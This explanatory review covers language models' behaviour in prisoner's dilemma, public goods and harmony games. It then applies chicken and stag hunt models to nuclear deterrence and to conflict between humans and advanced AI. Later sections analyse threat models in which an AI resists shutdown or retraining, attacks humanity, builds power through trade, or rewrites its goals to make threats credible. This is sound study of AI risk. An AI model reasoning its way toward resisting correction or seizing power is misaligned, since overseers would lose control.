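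3. Randomise the labels. A model may favour a letter, a colour or whichever option comes first. Gao and Raffo always used blue for cooperation, and one of their models chose blue in every round. It may have been cooperating, or it may just have preferred blue. Affonso drew one of six pairs of neutral letters for each match and shuffled the order of the options in every round.
4. Vary the opponents and the horizon. Against a partner that always cooperates, tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce identical moves, so a researcher could mistake a retaliator for a pushover. Changing how long the players stay together shows whether a model takes the future into account. People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed between rounds. None of the five small models that Gao and Raffo compared with them showed a drop of more than five percentage points, and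 one rose from 28% to 50%.
5. Inspect the last round, in matches whose length the model knows. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects has an average of 90%, close to the 100% of a model that never defects. The average hides the one round in which cooperating cannot bring any later reward.
6. Repeat the runs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one run may be a fluke. If a model cooperates in 7 runs out of 10, the 95% confidence interval stretches from about 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 78%. Ten rounds of one match do not count as ten runs, because each move depends on the earlier ones.
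7. Add a control game in which cooperating is best for each player. Defection there is a sign that the model is not working out its payoffs, so its defections in the prisoner's dilemma are poor evidence of self-interest.

De Melo and colleagues used a control of this kind, called the harmony game. Each player gets 8 points if both choose green, 7 if they choose differently and 3 if both choose blue, so green scores higher whatever the other player does. Three models from 2024 and early 2025 chose green only about 60% of the time. They often matched the other player's last move instead. Claude 3.5 wrote that blue would guarantee it at least 7 points, but blue could have given it only 3.

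Three newer models chose green in every round. When the researchers set the models' thinking to the minimum, they recorded one defection, by Claude Sonnet 4.6. After its partner had chosen blue four times in a row, the model switched to blue to pressure the partner, even though switching left the model worse off.

A model could also pass this control by cooperating in every game, whatever the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues caught that mistake with a game in which both players do best by choosing the move labelled as defection.

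### How widely models differ

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, the broadest comparison described so far. Ten of the games were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared fund. Most matches lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds.

Across the ten cooperation games, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, such as auctions. The table gives cooperation rates for eight of the models.

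| Model | All rounds | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
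| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In one of the three last-round patterns Affonso distinguishes, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may simply not apply backward induction. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fit the second explanation at least as well, since both played round 10 almost exactly as they played round 9.

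Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated for nine rounds with partners that reciprocated, then always defected in the tenth. GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Against tit for tat with the standard payoffs, defecting only in the last round earns 32 points, the most any strategy can get in ten rounds. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9 and shifted to defection in round 10. Affonso compares this with the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues.

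GPT-5 Nano defected from the start against every opponent. Constant defection earns only 14 points against tit for tat, less than half the available total, so the least cooperative model in the study was also bad at maximising its own score.

The averages need careful interpretation because the games and opponents varied. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff was 7, so a pair would earn more by taking turns defecting than by cooperating steadily. Sixteen cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five matches per pairing. Nine leading models played only the fixed strategies, with one match against each.

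The difference in opponents affects the cooperation rate of any model that reciprocates. Opponents cooperated in about 72% of rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, but in only about 50% with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If Opus had met opponents as uncooperative as Haiku's and responded to them as in the table, its cooperation rate would have been roughly 54%. Haiku's was 39.8%, so the difference in opponents accounts for more than half of the apparent gap between the two models. It makes little difference to GPT-5 Nano's rate, because that model hardly responded to its opponents.

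### Changes from one generation to the next

A developer's newer models often played quite differently from its older ones:

- Cooperation by OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini.
- Google's Flash models went the other way, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash.
- Larger models did not follow a steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

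In Affonso's study, defection rises from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Yet Affonso warns that a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times more often. That factor comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller and cheaper line.

Affonso also concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. The pattern is clearest for Anthropic, whose four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so a buyer would still have to test the particular version. None of the studies in this section includes a model from the second half of 2026, and differences this large between versions make it unsafe to assume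 that the results apply to later models.

### Tournaments with different chances of ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models respond to the chance of another round. They ran seven tournaments with the standard payoffs. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of ten programmed strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored above average gained copies. The prompt gave the models the probability that the match would end after each round and told them to maximise their total score.

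The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the mutation tournament, the researchers kept putting a random player back into the population. The last tournament began with four copies each of three language models, a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy and picks the best reply.

| Tournament | Chance of ending | Google: cooperation | OpenAI: cooperation | Google: final copies | OpenAI: final copies |
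|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Older models | 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models | 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Newer models | 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models | 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Newer models, mutation | 10% | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |
| Three developers | 10% | 93% | 96% | 6 | 3 |

Steady cooperation is an equilibrium when the chance of the game ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted accordingly. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and had disappeared by the third phase. It had been instructed to maximise its own score, so it failed to pursue its stated goal, whatever the cause. Without that instruction, the same moves might have been interpreted as generosity.

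Gemini won, but its score was low in absolute terms. The final population had 16 copies of Gemini and 8 of a strategy that defects first and then repeats its opponent's last move. Any two of these players would both defect in almost every round, earning 1 point each.

In the tournament with three developers, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 96% of the time and finished with five copies. It was the most forgiving model, cooperating 63% of the time after a partner exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Google's Gemini. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini cooperated so much because it recognised that its opponents could reason and punish. A simpler explanation is that its opponents cooperated more and Gemini reciprocated.

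The researchers ran each tournament only once. The cooperation rates are based on many matches, but each final population comes from a single run and might have been different in another.

### What the written reasons reveal

Before each move, the models in these tournaments wrote a short explanation, nearly 32,000 in all. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, which had both played in the tournaments, classified a random tenth of them. When the chance of the game ending was 75%, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of its 148 sampled explanations. GPT-4o mini did so in 3 of 10, a very small sample because it was eliminated early. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance but still concluded that cooperating would build trust in case the game went on.

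Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' explanations are part of how they decide. Their best example is a miscalculation Gemini made in one of its rare cooperative moves in that tournament. It wrote that a 75% chance of ending after each round meant four expected rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33. Cooperation would have made sense in a match of four rounds, so the move fits the miscalculation.

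This suggests that the reasons influenced the moves, particularly as the models had to write the reason first. But it is one case, and reasons and moves could also correlate if a model was already likely to make a particular move and wrote reasons to fit it. Researchers could test for influence directly by altering the explanation halfway through and checking whether the move changes.

The researchers also argue that uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers less useful. Those conditions rule out copying a fixed sequence of moves, but a model could still apply a memorised principle, such as the textbook lesson that a short horizon favours defection. The game was easy to recognise because the prompt labelled the moves C and D and used the standard payoffs.

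### Does reasoning lower cooperation?

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and companies train certain models specifically to do this. Li and Shirado tested whether writing out these steps makes a model less cooperative. In their one-shot public goods game, each of four players either keeps or contributes 100 points, and a contributor gets back only 50 of the points they put in.

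GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When it had to write five or six steps first, the rate dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by about 58%, though the request may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

The prompt did not state an objective, which probably affected the results. In one trial, the model started by clarifying the objective and finished with a step to "ensure self-interest", an instruction that was not in the prompt. Writing out the steps may therefore have changed how the model interpreted its task, as well as how carefully it compared the payoffs.

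Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o into groups with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason, for ten rounds of the public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more by contributing less. But all-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In groups with two of each, cooperation began at about 58% and fell below 50%, because GPT-4o reduced its contributions by more than o1 raised its own.

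*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The prompts again gave no goal. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. People contributed 18.3 in an experiment with the same structure.

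To enforce cooperation, the human players used 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model used more rewards than punishments. So even the models that matched human contributions were not following the same norm of punishing free riders.

Many of these comparisons change the model as well as the amount of reasoning. GPT-4o and o1, for instance, also differ in their training. The table separates these comparisons from those that change only the amount of reasoning, and adds Affonso's results for models with a thinking mode.

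| Comparison | Same model? | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no steps or 15 steps | Yes | One-shot public goods | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off or on | Yes | One-shot public goods | 99% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off or on | Yes | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off or on | Yes | Affonso's ten games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
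| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off or on | Yes | Affonso's ten games | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| o3-mini, low or high effort | Yes | Repeated public goods | 46% of tokens | 63% of tokens |
| GPT-4o and o1 | No | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | No | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | No | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 3% | 0% |

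The largest drops in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma come from comparisons between different models. When reasoning was varied within a single model, only GPT-4o became much less cooperative. Thinking made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. Models trained to reason have often cooperated less in one-shot and public goods games, but these results do not show that the reasoning itself is the cause.

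### Newer models and the last round

In repeated games, a model that reasons about its own payoff should often cooperate. De Melo and colleagues had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Some partners used an extortion strategy and others a generous one. The prompt gave each partner a good, bad or unknown reputation, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face.

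Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 responded strongly to their partner's strategy, cooperating on average 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Reputation had less effect, and facial expressions had none overall, although a friendly face had made the older models more cooperative. Overall cooperation ranged from 52% to 57%, no lower than in the older models. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, since the newer models also differ in size and training.

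The three newer models behaved very differently in the last round with a generous partner. The table shows how often they cooperated, and how often people did in an earlier study of the same game.

| | Good reputation | Unknown reputation | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |

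In the last round, GPT-5.2 defected against partners with a good reputation and a friendly face, even though it rated them very likely to cooperate. Defecting earned it 7 points instead of 5. Fear that these partners would defect therefore does not explain its choice.

These results only partly match Affonso's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated to the end in both studies. The Gemini 3 models defected in the last round of Affonso's matches, but Gemini 3 Flash often cooperated in the last round of this study. Affonso puts typical human cooperation in the final round at 10% to 20%, far below the roughly 50% in this table. Last-round behaviour thus depends on the partner and the description of the game, for both people and models, so one test is not enough to classify a model as a last-round defector.

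### Why the models play as they do

Models may imitate the people whose writing they learned from, which could explain why they readily reciprocate and why the older models responded to friendly faces. Imitation does not explain why cooperation rates vary so widely, since the large models all learned from broadly similar text. It also fits badly with the results for the small models that Gao and Raffo tested. Three of the five cooperated at least 87% of the time even with changing partners, far more often than people did.

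Differences in developers' training explain the range better. After learning from text, most models get further training, which rewards responses that people or other models prefer. Li and Shirado suggest that this favours cooperative answers, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method produces more consistent ones. Experiments have shown that further training can push a model towards either cooperation or defection. But companies change many things between releases and publish few details, so nobody outside them can tell which change moved GPT-5 Mini to 6.3%.

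Memorised theory probably also influences how the models play. GPT-5 Nano used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and rarely mentioned fairness. Its constant defection is the textbook solution for a match of known length, but it scores poorly against opponents that reciprocate. A model that had calculated its best reply to those opponents would have cooperated until the last round.

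GPT-5.2 played most like a model calculating its own interest. It cooperated with generous partners while that benefited it, defected once they could no longer retaliate, and always chose the better move in the harmony game. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to defection when the chance of the game ending rose to 75%, which is also consistent with self-interest.

Extortion is the main exception. The newer models mostly did not cooperate steadily with an extortionate partner, although doing so would have earned them more in the long run, as it does against Press and Dyson's strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it was retaliating to give its partner a reason to cooperate. This would have made sense with a partner that could learn, but this one followed a fixed rule. The models may have been pursuing their own payoff but misunderstood their opponent, or they may have been unwilling to accept an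 unfair share.

### Why cooperation does not reveal a motive

Players with quite different objectives often make the same move. The table compares four such players. The third strongly dislikes being ahead. Its β, the weight on guilt in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, is above 0.4, which is the threshold for both the standard payoffs and those that de Melo and colleagues used.

| Situation | Maximises own payoff | Maximises joint payoff | Dislikes being ahead | Copies the partner's last move |
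|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a long match with tit for tat | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Last round with a partner who has always cooperated | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Partner who always defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Harmony game, partner keeps choosing the worse move | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

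A test that used only the first row could not tell any of them apart. A high cooperation rate against reciprocating partners is therefore compatible with both pure self-interest and complete concern for the joint payoff.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round, seldom cooperated with extortionate partners and chose the better move in the harmony game. Of the four objectives, a dislike of being ahead fits these choices best, but they don't prove that the model has that objective. A habit of being fair in anything that looks like a social dilemma would produce the same moves, and might not carry over to a setting that looks different.

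Defection is also ambiguous, because a model that defects may not be self-interested. In Li and Shirado's experiments, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. But when it could divide 100 points with a partner who had no say, it gave away 49 on average, while a self-interested player would have given nothing. Similarly, o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 games and gave away 42 points.

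The points in these tests were also worth nothing to the models, although De Melo and colleagues repeated the instructions from the human study, in which points bought tickets for a $30 lottery. A model that takes 5 points instead of 7 does not give up a chance of real money, as a person would, so its choice is weak evidence of altruism.

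## When defection by both would ruin both

In the standard game, each player gets 1 if both defect, which is more than the 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose instead that mutual defection ruins both players and gives each −10, while the other payoffs stay at 5, 3 and 0. A player facing a cooperator still does better by defecting (5 rather than 3), but a player facing a defector now does better by cooperating (0 rather than −10). Game theorists call this game chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

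Defection no longer dominates, so a self-interested agent has to predict the other player's move. In two of the game's equilibria, one player defects and the other cooperates. Mutual destruction is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 10 points by switching to cooperation.

### How often self-interested players collide

In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. A is willing to randomise only if both moves pay the same on average. If B defects with probability q:

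- Cooperating pays A 3(1 − q).
- Defecting pays A 5(1 − q) − 10q.

These are equal when 12q = 2, so each player defects with probability 1/6. Both defect in 1 game out of 36. For other payoffs, the probability is (T − R)/(T − R + S − P).

| Payoff for mutual defection | Each defects | Both defect | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 in 3 | 4 in 9 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 2.5 |
| −100 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 2,601 | 2.94 |

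As the disaster gets worse, it becomes rarer so quickly that the players do better on average. But this holds only if each player correctly judges how likely the other is to defect. If A thinks the probability that B will defect is below 1/6, A's best move is to defect with certainty. If B thinks the same about A, both defect and both are ruined. A self-interested agent will therefore risk ruin for 2 extra points if it thinks the risk is small enough, even though it doesn't seek ruin.

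### When defection is only a precaution

Another change to the payoffs produces the stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If T is 2, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so neither player is tempted to exploit the other's cooperation.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
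|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Chicken | 5, 3, −10, 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Cooperate | Defect |

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A self-interested player defects only because it expects the other to. With these payoffs, it should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

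### Nuclear deterrence

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a nuclear standoff as a stag hunt. Each side can weaken the other's arsenal by striking first but can't destroy all of it. In each pair of payoffs, side A's comes first.

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B is going to refrain, A loses 2 points by striking because B retaliates. If B is going to strike, A loses 4 points by striking too, but 5 by refraining. A should refrain if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is above one third.

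If enough weapons would survive any attack, a strike can't prevent retaliation or limit the damage, so refraining is never the worse choice. According to the essay, however, real arsenals are never perfectly secure.

A large first-strike advantage has the opposite effect. If a surprise attack destroys so much of the other side's arsenal that the attacker's payoff is 1 instead of −2, the payoffs become 1, 0, −4 and −5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Striking dominates, and each side ends up with −4 although both prefer peace. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore be a catastrophe, as long as being the only victim is even worse.

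*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays, assuming that a side that waits is safe. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the strike itself, the prize for success must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the required prize falls steeply as the strike becomes more reliable:

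| Chance of disarming the other side | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 |
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 99% | 20 |

Two states can face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to build weapons and, once both have armed, a stag hunt when deciding whether to use them. In the essay's example, an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a side that has the only one can take 2 from the other. A side therefore gets 1 if it alone arms, 0 if neither arms, −1 if both arm and −2 if only the other arms, which makes the decision to arm a prisoner's dilemma.

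Some people argue that this distinction disappears in a race to build superintelligent AI, because building the system amounts to using it. *Strategic Preemption* notes that the loser of such a race would have no second strike. The essay argues that shared danger can restrain both sides even without retaliation. Suppose the winner gains W and the loser loses W, but with probability q the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose D instead. Building while the other side pauses then has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. This is better than a mutual pause, which has a payoff of 0, only if q is below W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10% and a stag hunt when it is above.

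### Are humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and advanced AI systems will face a prisoner's dilemma by default. They mean systems that can do most human work, pursue some goals people don't want, and could either win or lose a conflict with humanity. For humans, "attack" means shutting such a system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals. In each pair of payoffs, the humans' payoff comes first.

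| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore AI | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These are the standard payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so attacking is the dominant strategy. Salib and Goldstein base them on current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. An owner gains by replacing a system that spends resources on unwanted goals, and the authorities would support the owner. The system can't achieve its goals if it is switched off, so it gains by resisting. Each side also has reason to disable the other permanently, since a partial attack would invite a counterattack.

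Salib and Goldstein call mutual conflict the worst result for everyone, but in their game, as in the standard one, each side does worse if only the other attacks. If war left both sides with less than 0, the game would be chicken. They acknowledge that chicken or a stag hunt might fit better, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these games to escape. Their claim that conflict is the default therefore depends on the assumption that a side under attack does better by attacking too.

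### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein reject two legal remedies. Threatening to punish AI systems for bad behaviour would do little to deter them, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed might work, but only with some payoffs. If the humans exploit an AI that obeys, the AI must get more than 1,000, or it would do better to attack. The humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave it alone. With 5,000 to divide, they could take 3,500 and leave the AI 1,500. If a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, no division would satisfy both conditions. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because the more generous it is, the more humans would give up by keeping it.

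One proposal is to give AI systems the rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to fight would be useless, since the winner of a war could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small trades, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. If each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

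The result is a stag hunt. If trade is eventually worth 10,000 to each side, a side does better by trading than by attacking if it thinks the chance that the other will trade is above one in six. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium. They suggest granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous, to show that humans intend to trade.

The model makes trade look safer than it may be, because an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total however much it has already earned. An attacker that kept its earlier earnings would compare the 5,000 only with the value of future trade. If another exchange follows each one with probability δ, that value is 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but when δ is below 0.9994, no number of exchanges is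 enough. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, they would attack at the start, by backward induction.

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better at everything could gain by leaving less valuable tasks to people and spending its time on more valuable ones. They accept that this could fail, for example if AI systems were short of energy that people also need to survive.

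Another worry is that an AI could use its earnings to become strong enough to attack without risk. Salib and Goldstein answer that their model predicts conflict anyway if AIs have no rights, so trade would at worst delay it. They admit that humans might have no chance of winning the delayed war. To prevent this, they suggest limits on self-improvement, compulsory disclosure, and defences such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

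*Against Coercion* (2026) also proposes property rights for AI. It gives one reason a superintelligent system would keep to the bargain once it had those rights, among others: the bargain would also protect AI systems from each other. That protection would give little reason for restraint to a system that could overpower all the others.

Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have objected that AI rights would make it harder to require an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law would still allow a reversible shutdown that preserves the system's data, much as it allows quarantine and detention before trial. They also say that corporate-style rights avoid the problem, because a state can dissolve a corporation. But they doubt that rights a state can take away would secure cooperation when an AI's survival is at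 stake. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to override AI rights after a serious attack, which may reassure humans but gives an AI less reason to rely on its rights.

### Misjudged strength and shifting power

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why highly capable AI systems would fight when they would all prefer some other outcome. Clifton says the main causes are private information, an inability to make binding promises, and a failure to coordinate.

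Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model to show how disagreement about who would win could lead to war. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute and the winner would take the rest. If both sides think they have a 50% chance of winning, each values war at 40% of the total, and any division that gives both more than 40% is better for them than fighting. But if each side is 70% confident of winning, each values war at 56%, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI systems, because the abilities of AI systems are hard to measure and there are no past wars between the two to learn from. Each side might also bluff.

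Two sides that agree about their chances of winning a war may still fight if those chances are about to change. Suppose humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war against AI this year but only a 10% chance next year, and whoever won a war this year would control the remaining resources in both years.

1. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of a year's resources in each year, or 1.44 in all.
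2. If they wait, the AI could expect 0.72 from a war next year, so it would accept no less. That leaves humans at most 0.28.
3. Even if the AI gave up everything this year, humans would get only 1.28 by waiting.

The AI could prevent the war by promising to take less next year, but only if humans had reason to believe it.

Machines may be better than people at solving both problems. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor to carry out a treaty. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that reveal private information only if the other side commits to an agreement. But early systems might be able to start a war before they can make such arrangements, or might fear falling behind while they try.

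Coordination can fail even without these problems. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, in which each side limits its attacks only if it expects the other to. This draws on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy and argued that such limits depend on conspicuous boundaries, like a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Boundaries work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own.

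Deterrence also fails if one side doesn't know about it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about a proposal for states to deter each other from racing to build advanced AI by threatening sabotage. The threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be somebody who hasn't heard of it.

### Threats and commitments

Suppose A warns B that it will answer defection with defection. Carrying out the threat earns A 1 point instead of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken A loses 10 points. So if B defects anyway in chicken, a self-interested A does better to back down. If B knows this, it has no reason to take the warning seriously. Threats of nuclear retaliation have the same problem, because retaliating can't undo the attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling analysed threats like these, which benefit the threatener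 only if the other side believes them and hurt both sides if carried out.

A can make its threat believable by removing its own ability to back down. A program could do this by showing B that its code always retaliates. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might change its own objective to make others believe its promises and threats, provided they can at least partly observe that objective. A self-interested agent could therefore have a reason to become one that would choose ruin over giving way.

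A can use commitment to exploit B as well as to deter it. If A commits to defecting and B finds out in time, B's best reply is to cooperate, and A gets 5. If A would otherwise get 3 from mutual cooperation, the commitment is worthwhile only if A thinks B is more than 13/15 (about 87%) likely to give way. If mutual destruction is worth −100 to A instead of −10, that likelihood must be above 98%.

Commitment is dangerous because both players may commit before either sees what the other has done. A committed player gets 5 against an uncommitted one, two uncommitted players can get 3 each by cooperating, and two committed players get −10 each. Choosing whether to commit is therefore another game of chicken, with the same mixed equilibrium as before.

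Clifton regards incompatible commitments as a central example of how rational agents could end up in catastrophic conflict. Better technology for making commitments doesn't solve this problem, because the agents still have to commit without knowing what others have committed to. It could even increase the losses, since an agent whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

Clifton describes several precautions. Agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their first commitments clash. Designers could also give an AI a surrogate goal, such as preventing a harmless act like simulating clouds, and have it respond to threats against that goal as it would to threats against what its owner values. An opponent could then threaten the harmless act instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. Related work on "safe Pareto improvements", ways of bargaining that leave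 no side worse off than before, aims to limit the harm from failed negotiations. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that the results so far rest on assumptions that researchers still need to relax or understand better.

### Spite and the wish to win

A spiteful agent, which counts the other player's loss as a gain, is harder to deter. In chicken with mutual destruction at −10, an agent that places weight a on the other's payoff values ruin at −10(1 + a) and giving way to a defector at 5a, because the defector gets 5 and the agent gets 0. It therefore prefers ruin if a is below −2/3.

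An agent that maximises relative score, with a = −1, is well past that threshold. It values giving way at −5 but mutual destruction at 0, because both sides lose equally. It also does better by defecting against a cooperator, so defection dominates. Two such agents would destroy each other however terrible the outcome, provided it was equally bad for both. Rewarding a program for beating its opponent is therefore much more dangerous in chicken than in the standard game, where mutual defection still gives each agent 1.

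Clifton thinks agents that care only about harming another are quite unlikely, but weaker spite also makes conflict less bad for an agent, so it will accept fewer settlements. Training could produce spite by accident if it selects the agents that do best relative to their opponents. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept a settlement they dislike. Two such agents that want different settlements would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments.

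### An agent that gives its own destruction no weight

All these calculations assume that mutual destruction lowers the agent's payoff. But a program's objective may count only points or completed tasks, so that being destroyed earns it 0 instead of −10. In a single game, defecting would then earn it 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and either move would earn it 0 against a defector. A threat to destroy such an agent would not deter it from defecting, because its objective gives no value to survival.

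Most lasting goals give an agent an indirect reason to survive. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". An agent that expects 3 points a round, with a 90% chance of each further round, would lose 27 expected points if it were destroyed after the current round. That loss can deter it from risking destruction even though survival is not part of its objective.

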